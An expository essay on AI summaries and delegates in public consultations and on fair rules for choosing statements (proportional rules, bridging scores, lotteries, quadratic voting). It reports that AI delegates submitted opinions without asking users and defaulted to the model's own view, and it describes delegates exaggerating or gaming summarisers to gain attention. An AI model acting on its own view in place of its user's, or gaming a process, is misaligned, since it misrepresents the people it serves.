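Researchers have since tested whether ordinary AI summaries treat minority views fairly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 models on ten questions, using 300 Americans' opinions on each question. Another 4,500 people wrote their views and rated summaries, partly on how well each summary represented those views. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores summaries from 0 to 1.

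For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, the opinions of people who said theirs did scored up to 0.08 lower for representation than everyone else's. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find people with unusual reasoning, such as someone who welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. Their opinions scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Between randomly chosen groups, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

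The minority who felt alone in their views hardly overlapped with the minority who had rare arguments. Those who felt alone often held common views, and those with rare arguments often didn't realise their arguments were rare. A platform that protects only one of these groups will therefore miss most of the other.

The gaps are small, and the scoring model is imprecise, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. If it underrates unusual opinions, some of the gap could come from the scoring rather than the summaries. A less publicised result is more relevant to the optimistic case. Average scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, but adding the other 200 didn't raise them further.

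Mahajan looked at a real consultation, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. A participant's coverage score is the similarity between their response and the nearest sentence in the official summary:

coverage of person i = the highest similarity between i's response and any of the six sentences

As a baseline, Mahajan repeatedly drew six participants at random and used their responses as a summary. Average coverage was 0.514 under the official education summary, 9.1 per cent lower than the 0.565 under the random responses. Average coverage under the summary on safety and public trust was 8.0 per cent lower than under the random responses.

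Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average, which gives 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. These totals mean little, because about 16 per cent of cases fall that far below the average in any bell-shaped distribution. The differences between groups are more informative. Mahajan's threshold excludes 79 per cent of a group of 173 people who criticised educational technology, 88 per cent of a group of 193 who distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and none of a group of 335 who wrote about skills for the workforce.

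Dissent doesn't explain the whole pattern. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people who were sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of those who wanted transparency and regulation did, even though the summary opened with transparency. Some of the shortfall against random responses may also come from style, since members of the public probably write more like each other than like a ministry. And because officials checked and refined the AI's work, we can't tell from the study which omissions came from the models and which from the staff. The study is still good evidence that some of the strongest critics were hard to find in the published text.

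Mahajan also found that only 13 per cent of the key phrases in the education responses, and 18 per cent of those in the trust responses, had a match in the summary. Mahajan goes too far in calling this inconsistent with good-faith compression, because the software extracted 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from each set of responses. Even an honest summary of that length would have missed most of the phrases in the responses.

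A summary can also vary with who seems to have written the comment. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 182 comments on US environmental rules. The researchers removed clues about the writers, added invented names and occupations, and ran every version through eight models, producing more than 106,000 summaries. When a comment was attributed to a street vendor, its summary kept about 1 per cent less of the original meaning than when the same comment was attributed to a financial analyst, and the language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Gender made no difference, spelling mistakes made almost no difference, and the results for race were inconsistent.

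One per cent is unlikely to change a decision by itself. The choice of model may matter more. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. On 150 comments that people had labelled, all four models were 93 to 96 per cent accurate at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But they sorted the arguments very differently. One model found 137 themes on average, and another found 237. An agency that tested only for this kind of accuracy would have considered the models interchangeable, even though each would have given its officials a different picture of the debate.

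When Najera and colleagues gave the models a fixed list of 17 categories written by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list hid the differences without resolving them, because a comment that made several arguments still had to be put in one category. They suggest running several models and sending the comments on which the models disagree to a person.

A contribution's position in the input may also affect how well AI represents it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models use information in the middle of long texts less reliably, which could penalise speakers for when they spoke. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order with short written opinions.

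Newer models may well narrow several of these gaps. They still won't be able to fit 2,496 responses into six sentences.

### Tracing each clause to its source

If a summary must leave things out, participants could at least see what it left out. Zaghouani proposes a way to do this, though nobody has tested the full design. Software would split the summary into clauses and score how similar each clause is to each contribution. For each clause, it would then delete the likely sources, generate the clause again and measure how much it changed. Participants could ask what their contribution influenced, and officials could trace a clause back to its sources.

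The deletion step matters because similar wording doesn't prove influence. But if 300 people ask for benches, deleting any one of their messages will change almost nothing, so the test will suggest that none of them had influence. To detect their influence, the operator would have to delete all 300 messages at once.

To measure what is missing, the software works in the other direction and starts from the contributions:

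erasure = the sum, over all critiques marked as important, of salience × (1 − best match)

Salience is a weight for how important the critique is, and the best match is its highest similarity to any clause in the summary. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 participants in a transport consultation want wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", so their critique has a best match of 0.52, below the suggested warning level of 0.7. With a salience of 0.85, a critique like theirs would add 0.85 × (1 − 0.52), or about 0.41, to the erasure score. One of the 12 challenges the clause, and the software offers other wordings for the participant to choose from. If the chosen wording raised the match to 0.9, the critique would add only 0.085.

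This would have helped Canadians who wondered where their objections went, but someone still has to decide which critiques are important. Zaghouani would combine how rare a view is, how distinctive it is and how many participants flag it, but an organised group can have its members flag its own critique. Tracing also doesn't make room for more views in the summary. If all 2,496 people demanded a clause and got one, the council would again have to read 2,496 clauses.

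People would also have to handle disputes. Zaghouani estimates that 50,000 participants would require more than 24 hours of review by human facilitators, and describes the facilitators' workload as the practical limit.

### Sending a delegate

All these systems still require people to turn up and write something. An AI delegate, an agent that takes part on one person's behalf, could remove that requirement. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people's agents deliberate for them. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

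A user's agent first interviews the user and writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that the user can edit. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to represent the user. It then writes an opinion from the memory without asking the user. Users can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them on the topic first.

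Each agent can read all the opinions and propose a group statement if it thinks an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents next check in. There is no final round, so the winner can change whenever someone joins or edits an opinion.

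Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, to see whether agents conveyed what was distinctive about their users. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems were just as similar, and those from agents with longer memories were no more distinctive.

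Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, the obvious explanation is that agents fall back on the model's default answer when they don't know the user's. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among AI agents, similarly reports that agents that start with different evidence and positions often end up at the position the underlying model already tended toward.

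When an AI agent interviews citizens, its choice of questions can shift their answers. Low and Duys point out in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that a parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, but against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This is agenda control again, but in thousands of private conversations that no one else can inspect.

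Low and colleagues compared the site's aggregation method with nine others across ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed whether each result represented the agents and whether a policymaker could act on it. The site's winning statements did best on representation but poorly on usefulness, where one judge gave them 2.2 out of 5 and the other 1.5. A single model told to "be specific" wrote the most usable statements. The judges disagreed about whether those statements were representative. One preferred them to a plain AI summary in 26 per cent of clear-cut comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. The researchers did not ask the users, who could have settled the disagreement.

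Users can correct anything their agent does, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. Some of the others may have been happy with what they saw. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't affect them. If so, governments would have the same problem, because few people expect a consultation to change anything. Corrections to an agent's memory apply only to future deliberations, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in 30 earlier ones has to find and fix each by hand.

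### When everyone has an agent

Habermolt's agents mostly competed over wording. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that act for different people and have to share something scarce. They built 77 scenarios around four resources: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for software changes. In each, they compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everybody.

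The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams running the stronger of two Claude models achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for the coordinator. The share of agents that never acted was higher in larger teams. With the weaker model, 66 per cent of agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

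The group orders most closely resemble the problem of being heard. One user would make a particular request, such as for only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94 per cent of completed team orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the text in front of that agent included the request in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, about 73 per cent succeeded with the stronger model, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without that block.

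Separate agents can succeed. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of the stronger model's teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84 per cent. But those instructions worked because it was clear that the priority was to see urgent patients that day. Paliskara and colleagues could likewise score the computing jobs because they had assigned each one a value. In a public consultation, people disagree about what should come first. A single coordinator might still be more orderly than many delegates, but whoever ran it would decide whose needs were urgent.

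Delegates in a consultation would compete for officials' attention. Suppose that in a town of 50,000 people, 500 each send the council a statement, and councillors will read ten, or one in every 50. If half the town had delegates and each delegate submitted one statement, councillors would read one in every 2,500. The delegates could read and judge all 25,000 statements, which no human crowd could do, so the approval matrix would no longer be mostly empty. But its entries would be guesses about what people think, and the councillors would still read only ten statements.

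Delegates would also learn which kinds of comments are represented best. Mahajan found that the Canadian summaries covered longer and more assertive responses better, and Kim and colleagues found that a financial analyst's comment was preserved slightly better than a street vendor's. A street vendor's delegate might therefore write at length, sound certain and not mention its user's job. Once everyone's delegate used these tactics, none would have an advantage over the others, but people who wrote for themselves would be less well represented. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could also send several agents, or have one exaggerate.

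Much of the extra text would be repetition. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models in 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Those models weren't representing particular people. A good delegate should produce more varied arguments, but the Habermolt opinions suggest that this isn't guaranteed. A rule that counts support could then treat an argument that models often produce as public opinion, and the one message about the kerb would be among 25,000 others instead of 500.

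Writing to the council used to take an evening. This kept out people without a free evening, but it also limited how much everyone else sent. With an AI delegate, sending another statement takes almost no effort, and a resident who doesn't send more has a smaller chance of being heard than before.

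## Can places be shared out by support alone, without a price?

The simplest way to choose what a council reads is to count approvals and take the statements with the most. Suppose the council will read ten statements, and 60 people approve one set of ten while 40 people approve a different set of ten. Each statement in the first set has 60 approvals and each in the second has 40, so the first set fills every place. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, use this example to show how a popularity ranking can leave 40 per cent of participants with nothing they support. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, point out that a majority of 51 per cent would be enough to fill every place.

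In the example, the ranking treats each place as a separate contest, so the same people win every time, even though nobody cheats or controls the agenda. Other rules try to share places better without charging anyone for attention. Proportional rules give groups places according to their size, bridging rules favour statements that people on opposite sides approve, and lotteries choose at random.

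### Giving each group its share

Imagine that 100 residents have judged every statement about the shopping street, and that the council will read three of them. Sixty residents approve closing the street to cars at weekends, planting trees and adding benches. Thirty-five approve keeping access for deliveries and adding parking spaces. The other five approve only fixing the kerb that blocks wheelchairs.

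Justified representation is a minimum standard of fairness for such cases. When k places are filled, if at least 1/k of the participants all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a selected statement. With three places, a group needs at least 34 people to qualify. The 35 who want deliveries qualify, so a slate of closure, trees and benches violates the standard. The five who want the kerb fixed are too few to qualify.

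The standard is weak enough that a slate could include a statement only two of the 35 approved and still pass, because the other 33 would be too small a group to complain. Revel and colleagues note that the algorithms people normally use to meet the standard don't produce slates like that.

Two scores ask for more, and Grossi sets them side by side. The harmonic score counts 1 for the first selected statement a person approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and adds this up over everyone. The coverage score counts 1 for each person who approves at least one selected statement and 0 for everyone else. Here is how they rate four possible slates:

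| Slate | Total approvals | Harmonic score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| closure, trees, benches | 180 | 60 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 110 | 60 |
| closure, trees, deliveries | 155 | 60 × (1 + 1/2) + 35 = 125 | 95 |
| closure, deliveries, parking | 130 | 60 + 35 × (1 + 1/2) = 112.5 | 95 |
| closure, deliveries, kerb | 100 | 60 + 35 + 5 = 100 | 100 |

Counting approvals selects the first slate, the harmonic score selects the second, and the coverage score selects the last. Under the harmonic score, each extra statement for the same people adds less to the total, so at some point another group's first statement adds more. In the example, the harmonic score gives the 60 people six of the ten places and the 40 people four. Many countries use the same arithmetic, the D'Hondt method, to divide seats in parliament among parties, but here nobody has to found a party or say which group they belong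 to.

Only the coverage score brings the kerb to the council's attention. It does this by giving five people as much space as 60, so a councillor who saw the slate without any numbers could not tell which view was common. The harmonic score reflects the proportions better, but it gives almost no weight to a group too small to fill a place.

### What the guarantee costs

Operators usually want a slate to have other qualities too, such as civility or popularity, and may worry that a fairness guarantee will reduce these qualities. Revel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, measured this effect using comments about campus protests. The comments came from two sessions, each with about 300 participants, on Remesh, a commercial platform where people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers.

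For each of ten questions, the researchers filled eight places with comments, once with each of three rankings. The first ranked comments by number of approvals. The second ranked them by the lowest of their approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third used software ratings for qualities such as curiosity, nuance and respect. The researchers then repeated each selection, requiring justified representation. The "price" is the slate's total score without the requirement divided by its total score with it.

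| Ranking | Participants with no comment they approve, without the guarantee | With the guarantee | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among political groups | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Software's rating of the text | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

A price of 1.05 means giving up about 5 per cent of the score. With eight places, the guarantee could in the worst case cut the score of the lowest-approval ranking to an eighth. The loss was small here because one or two comments were always enough to satisfy every group with a claim, which left at least six places for the ranking to fill as before. Revel and colleagues prove that a low price is typical when opinion falls into a few groups. If there are k places and g groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve, the price is at most k/(k − g). For two groups and eight places, that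 is 8/6, or about 1.33.

Even the 1.18 probably overstates the price. The slates chosen by the text-rating software already met the guarantee on all ten questions, so a perfect algorithm would have kept them, at a price of exactly 1. The loss came from the shortcut the researchers used, which picks comments that represent many people before it considers the ranking.

The results for representation are less certain. Participants had judged only a few comments each, so the researchers relied on Remesh's predictions for the full table and counted a predicted chance above one half as approval. They also re-ranked old comments without showing the new slates to any participants.

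### When most votes are missing

Halpern and colleagues looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicted votes. They illustrate how many votes can be missing with a conversation about ride-sharing held on Polis for the Taiwanese government. Participants submitted 197 statements, and each person voted on an average of 10.57 of them, about 5 per cent.

To choose a fair slate, a platform needs to know which statements share supporters, as well as how popular each one is. Suppose there are two places, half the town approves only the trees, and the other half approves both parking and deliveries. All three statements have 50 per cent approval, but a fair slate has to include the trees. The platform can distinguish the trees from the other two only if it asks some people about more than one statement.

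The 197 statements in Taiwan form 19,306 pairs, and a person who judges ten statements covers 45 of them. Larger slates can depend on overlaps among three or more statements, which are even harder to observe. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some slate sizes, the number of participants needed grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements if the platform fixes all its questions in advance. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the participants needed by 2,048.

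If the platform can adapt its questions as votes come in, the problem becomes manageable, and the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. The platform keeps a provisional slate and shows each new participant the whole slate along with some other statements. Because the same people judge both, the platform can tell whether the supporters of another statement already have something they like on the slate. It replaces a statement on the slate whenever doing so would raise the harmonic score.

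This guarantee is still impractical, because with 197 statements, eight places and 20 judgements per person, the formula requires more than 100 billion participants for 95 per cent certainty. The formula covers the worst case, and real conversations are much easier. The researchers tested an improved version on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters, choosing slates of five, seven and ten. In 83 per cent of cases, the slate passed a test that is sufficient for a stronger form of justified representation, under which larger groups can claim several places. A popularity ranking with access to every vote passed the same test in 62 per cent of cases.

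The difference was clearer when Halpern and colleagues mixed votes from two Reddit forums, one for general politics and one for conservatives. Filling ten places by popularity left about a quarter of voters with at most one comment they approved of. Filling them by harmonic score, with full information, left fewer than a tenth in that position.

Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) did the same for the coverage score in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*. Even when every vote is known, finding the slate with the best coverage can take impractically long. A simple method is to pick the most approved statement, then repeatedly add the one approved by the most people who don't approve of any statement chosen so far. This method always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, and no fast method can guarantee more unless a central conjecture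 in computer science is false.

The same method can work from samples when votes are missing, but a guarantee again requires more votes than people will give. For 1,000 statements and eight places, Lindeboom and colleagues calculate that it takes 432,920 judgements, or 433 from each of 1,000 participants, to be 95 per cent sure of reaching 85 per cent of that 63 per cent. But on 18 Polis datasets, asking each person to judge only about 20 statements gave 85 to 95 per cent of the coverage achieved with complete votes. Wrong answers reduced coverage more than missing votes did. When a tenth of the answers were also wrong, the figure fell to between 70 and 80 per cent.

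On the same datasets, selecting for coverage reached only about 6 per cent more people than ranking by popularity. Popularity therefore does fairly well in many conversations, presumably because plenty of statements appeal to nearly everyone. Halpern and colleagues removed statements with more than 60 per cent approval before running their tests. Proportional rules matter most when opinion splits into blocs, which is also when the losing bloc has most reason to distrust the process. Both teams had to use predictions to fill gaps in old Polis data, so their results may overstate how well the methods represent people with unusual views, whose votes are the hardest to predict.

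Adaptive questioning also has political drawbacks, because early participants influence what later ones see and whoever runs the software has to control the routing. The guarantee doesn't cover statements submitted late, because too few people are left to judge them. Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline, which some Polis conversations have had.

### Statements that nobody submitted

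All these methods choose among statements that participants wrote, but a group may agree on something that none of its members has expressed well. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the candidate statements. Its process produces several statements, which may contradict each other, whereas the Habermas Machine is meant to find one that the whole group can endorse.

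The process needs a model that can predict how a given person would rate a given statement, and write a statement that a group of a given size would rate highly. With 100 people and five places, each statement should stand for 20 people. A statement's score is the lowest rating it would get from the 20 people who like it most, and the model looks for the statement with the highest score. That statement joins the slate, the 20 people leave the pool, and the process repeats with the other 80.

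The resulting slate satisfies what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement on the slate is matched with an equal share of the participants. There must then be no group, large enough to fill a place, whose members would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level but were all matched with statements they rate below it. If the model did both its jobs perfectly, this would hold for every statement anyone could write.

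Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They collected the views of 100 US residents, used GPT-4o to produce five statements, and asked another 100 residents to rate them. The researchers then matched the statements with equal-sized blocs of raters. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their bloc's statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale. These ratings are remarkably high for such a divisive subject, but they measure how well a statement described people's views, not whether it would tell an official anything new.

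The model's predictions were off by 0.93 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

In a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove that a version of the guarantee holds despite such errors, though it weakens gradually as they grow. They also replace the fixed number of places with a word limit, because a slate with few statements can still be long. Groups then share the words in proportion to their size. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and a tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each opinion meets ordinary justified representation but gives a misleading picture of how opinion is divided. Under the new rule, the nine get 90 per cent of the words.

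For the shopping street, a 100-word limit would entitle the five residents to five words, enough for "Fix the kerb blocking wheelchairs". This is better for them than a slate of three whole statements, but it leaves no room for a reason. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on drug reviews and on a Polis conversation about improving a city, and it beat four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

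### When people leave the favourites to others

Proportional rules also change how people vote. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee of 38 residents in Winterthur, Switzerland, that gave CHF 378,901 to 43 of 121 proposed cultural projects. The committee used a version of the Method of Equal Shares. In the basic method, everyone gets the same amount of virtual money, and a project wins when its supporters can jointly cover its cost. The software then deducts each supporter's contribution, so people who have already won a lot have less left for other projects.

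This involves a kind of payment, but the software makes it on people's behalf, and only for projects that win. If the same method were used for the slate of three, each of the 100 residents would get 0.03 of a place. The group of 60 would have 1.8 places between them, enough for one. The group of 35 would have 1.05, also enough for one, and the group of five would have 0.15, which isn't enough for any. The third place would stay empty until the operator used another rule to fill it.

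In Winterthur, half of the virtual money belonged to individuals and half to eight groups, which each judged projects by one shared aim, such as helping newcomers. The groups met in the morning. In the afternoon, each person saw how much support the groups had given, then divided 20 points among at least three projects.

When a project's support from groups a person hadn't sat in rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the person would give it points nearly tripled. But when a project had more group support than its earlier online ratings would suggest, the odds fell to 0.38 times what they would otherwise have been. Yang and Scheurer think that people held back from projects that looked safe and saved their points for others. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the two measures overlap and the data come from a single committee. The survey afterwards does support the interpretation,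 as ten of 32 respondents said the algorithm had influenced their choices, and one reported skipping every project that already had very high group support.

The same temptation exists with slates. Suppose Chloe wants the street closed and the kerb fixed, and the closure is certain to be selected. Under the coverage score, she already counts as represented, so her support for fixing the kerb adds nothing. If she pretends not to care about the closure, her support for the kerb adds a full point. One person can do this safely, but if many supporters of the closure do it, the council may conclude that hardly anyone wants the street closed.

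### Looking for agreement across a divide

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Platforms can't measure that directly, so most look for "diverse approval", meaning that people who usually disagree approve of the same thing.

Polis does this by sorting participants into opinion groups. It uses a weighted lottery to choose which statements each person judges, then fills the gaps in the approval matrix with each statement's average vote. If there are 197 statements, each participant is a point in a 197-dimensional space. Principal component analysis flattens this space into a two-dimensional map while keeping the points as close as possible to where they were. The software then divides the map into groups so that people are near the centre of their own group.

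Each step can misrepresent people's opinions. Filling gaps with averages pulls people who have judged few statements towards the middle of the map. Grossi adds that principal component analysis wasn't designed for yes-or-no data, and leaves open whether the flattening and the grouping are sound choices for democratic deliberation.

To find common ground, Polis multiplies a statement's approval rates in the different groups. Suppose the software has found one group of 60 residents and another of 40:

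| Statement | Approval in the group of 60 | Approval in the group of 40 | Approval overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street at weekends | 95% | 10% | 61% | 0.095 |
| Add benches | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Fix the kerb | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.0025 |

The closure is slightly more popular than the benches, but the benches' bridging score is almost four times as high. A group's size makes no difference to this score. If the group of 40 shrank to ten, its members could still lower the score of anything they disliked, provided the software still recognised them as a group.

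Community Notes, the feature on X that adds context to misleading posts, avoids fixed groups. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes for helpfulness. In its original design, the software explained all the ratings with one equation:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

This method, called matrix factorisation, summarises a huge, mostly empty table of ratings with a few numbers for each row and column. The software searches for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, without being told what the viewpoints are. In practice, the viewpoint numbers tend to separate political camps. To appear publicly, a note generally needed a helpfulness term of at least 0.40, however high its average rating.

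Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters on one side call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and ten on the other call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. Its average rating is 0.9. But the equation can reproduce every rating with a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden. If both sides had given it 0.9 on average, its viewpoint would be 0 and its helpfulness 0.5, and it would appear. (The real software also penalises large numbers, especially for helpfulness, so actual values are lower.)

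This makes sense for checking facts, because a correction that only one side believes won't do much good. But in a consultation, a complaint may matter because only one group has experienced the problem. Nobody objects to fixing the kerb, but most people have never noticed it, and it has the lowest bridging score in the table. Complaints by one group about the other are likely to score badly too.

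Revel and colleagues suspect that bridging favours moderate comments over those of people with firmer convictions. They imagine fans of two rival basketball teams whose only shared interest is a player who once played for both. Posts about him would rank above everything the fans want to discuss. Their campus data offers some support for this. Ranking comments by their lowest approval across political groups left 15 per cent of participants with nothing they approved of, and the resulting slates violated justified representation on five of the ten questions.

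Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that conflict can drive social change, that some people reject building bridges to groups they consider abhorrent, and that left and right might bond over a shared prejudice against a minority. They reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more productive, not to eliminate it or draw everyone to the centre, and that people can react well to a statement they disagree with. They also want critics to compare bridging with current platforms, which often reward whatever provokes the most reactions.

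This is a fair defence of bridging as an aim, but a weaker one of the score Polis uses. Polis participants can only agree, disagree or pass, so they cannot record "I disagree, but the council should hear this." A platform could instead ask whether the council should hear each statement. It could also reserve places for groups that bridging leaves out. In the campus data, this cut the unrepresented share from 15 to 4 per cent, at a price of 1.06. Even then, a group would need an eighth of the participants to have a claim to one of eight places. The five residents in a hundred would need a slate of 20.

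### Drawing lots

A lottery can give very small groups a chance without anyone having to notice them first. If the council draws ten statements at random and 5 per cent of all statements are about the kerb, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The lottery needs no votes, so nobody can influence the result by controlling how statements are routed to voters, and a statement doesn't need majority support to be chosen.

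Random selection may also represent people better than one might expect. By Mahajan's measure, six randomly chosen responses to Canada's AI consultation were closer to what participants had written than the six sentences of the official summary.

A council usually holds only one draw, so the places may not match support. A view that accounts for 60 per cent of statements will get six of the ten places on average, but in about one draw in ten it will get three or fewer, or nine or more. A careless argument also has the same chance as a good one. Anyone who submits 50 statements gets 50 chances of being drawn, and AI delegates make it very easy to submit that many. The operator can prevent this by first drawing a person and then drawing one of that person's statements, as long as each account belongs to a different human.

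Lots are more commonly used to choose the people who listen. In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw a sample of the public, who meet with trained facilitators, study an issue and make recommendations. Ovadya and Thorburn cite assemblies on abortion law in Ireland and climate policy in France. Assemblies address the shortage of attention by increasing how much the listeners can take in, since a few dozen people with several days can absorb much more than a crowd that spends ten minutes clicking.

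Winterthur shows how far an actual committee can be from a random sample. The organisers drew 250 residents from the city's register. Forty-two agreed to take part and 38 stayed, even though everyone received CHF 500. Only three were aged 30 or under, and more than 60 per cent had a tertiary education. A small sample can also miss people by chance. Even if everyone invited had accepted, a group that made up 5 per cent of the city would have had no members on a committee of 38 about one time in seven.

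The committee also had too little time. Each member looked at about 30 of the 121 projects before the main workshop, but still saw many for the first time on the day. Yang and Scheurer report that members spent much of the workshop reading applications instead of discussing them, and recommend smaller groups with no more than 20 projects each. Someone then has to decide which group gets which projects, so a committee chosen by lot also needs a selection rule.

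### How much people care

An approval matrix doesn't record how much people care, so every proportional or bridging rule that relies on one has to treat five people who can't get into the shops the same as five who find the kerb slightly annoying. Better estimates of the missing votes wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show how much people care either.

Lotteries reflect how strongly people care only by accident, because people who care more are more likely to write a statement or accept an invitation and so enter the draw. But people with more free time or confidence are also more likely to take part, and a delegate that writes for everyone would remove most of the connection between caring and taking part.

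A platform could ask people to rate statements, as Fish and colleagues did, instead of approving them. Their seven-point scale measures how well a statement fits someone's view, not how much the issue matters to them. Someone mildly annoyed by the kerb might say that a statement calling it mildly annoying fits their view "exceptionally". Asking people how much an issue matters to them would be more direct, but they lose nothing by calling all their concerns vital.

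The 20 points in Winterthur were different, because a point given to one project couldn't go to another. A member who cared a great deal about a puppet theatre could show it by giving up influence over other projects. But everyone had to support at least three projects, so a member who cared about only one couldn't give it all 20 points.

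## What does quadratic voting measure, and does it suit attention?

In Winterthur, each extra point was as easy to give as the first, so a committee member who only slightly preferred one item had almost as much reason to pile points onto it as one who cared about little else. Quadratic voting discourages this by giving each person a fixed budget of voice credits and requiring v² credits for v votes on one item, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. *Quadratic Voting*, a guide from RadicalxChange, which promotes the method, suggests using it to divide a group's limited time, for example when setting a meeting agenda.

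### Why the price is a square

Suppose people pay for votes on a single yes-or-no question. Going from v votes to v + 1 costs (v + 1)² − v², or 2v + 1. If people can buy fractions of a vote, the price at the margin is 2v. Let u be what winning is worth to someone, and p the chance that one more vote will change the result. Another vote is then worth p × u, and the person keeps buying until the next vote costs as much as it is worth:

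2v = p × u, so v = (p/2) × u

If p is the same for everyone, a person with three times the stake buys three times as many votes. Adding up the votes on each side then gives the same winner as adding up the stakes.

Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price reliably leads people to buy votes in proportion to their stake. If v votes cost v^1.5, a person with three times the stake buys nine times as many votes. If they cost v³, the same person buys only 1.7 times as many. As the exponent falls towards 1, the person who cares most decides everything, and as it grows very large, everyone buys one vote.

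When a voter has a budget of credits and several concerns, each vote on one concern uses credits she could have spent on another. Suppose Ewa has 100 credits and the kerb matters three times as much to her as either the benches or the trees. She thinks a vote is equally likely to make a difference on each.

| | Kerb | Benches | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ewa's stake | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One vote per item | 1 | 1 | 1 |
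| One credit per vote | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic price | 9 | 3 | 3 |

With one vote per item, her votes don't show how much more she cares about one item than another. If each vote takes one credit, she puts all 100 credits on the kerb because each credit does the most good there, and she would do the same if she cared only slightly more about the kerb. Under quadratic voting, the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes. She then spends 81 credits on nine votes for the kerb and 9 credits on three votes for each of the others. A tenth vote for the kerb would take another 19 credits, more than the 18 she spends on the benches and trees together.

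### What the proof needs

The simple derivation assumes that everyone has the same chance of changing the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop that assumption and work out what self-interested voters would do. Their theorem covers one yes-or-no question on which people pay for votes with money. Each voter knows their own stake (what winning is worth to them) but not anyone else's. The stakes are drawn independently from a distribution everyone knows, and a very close result counts partly for each side. As the number of voters grows, the expected loss from choosing the side with the smaller total stake approaches zero.

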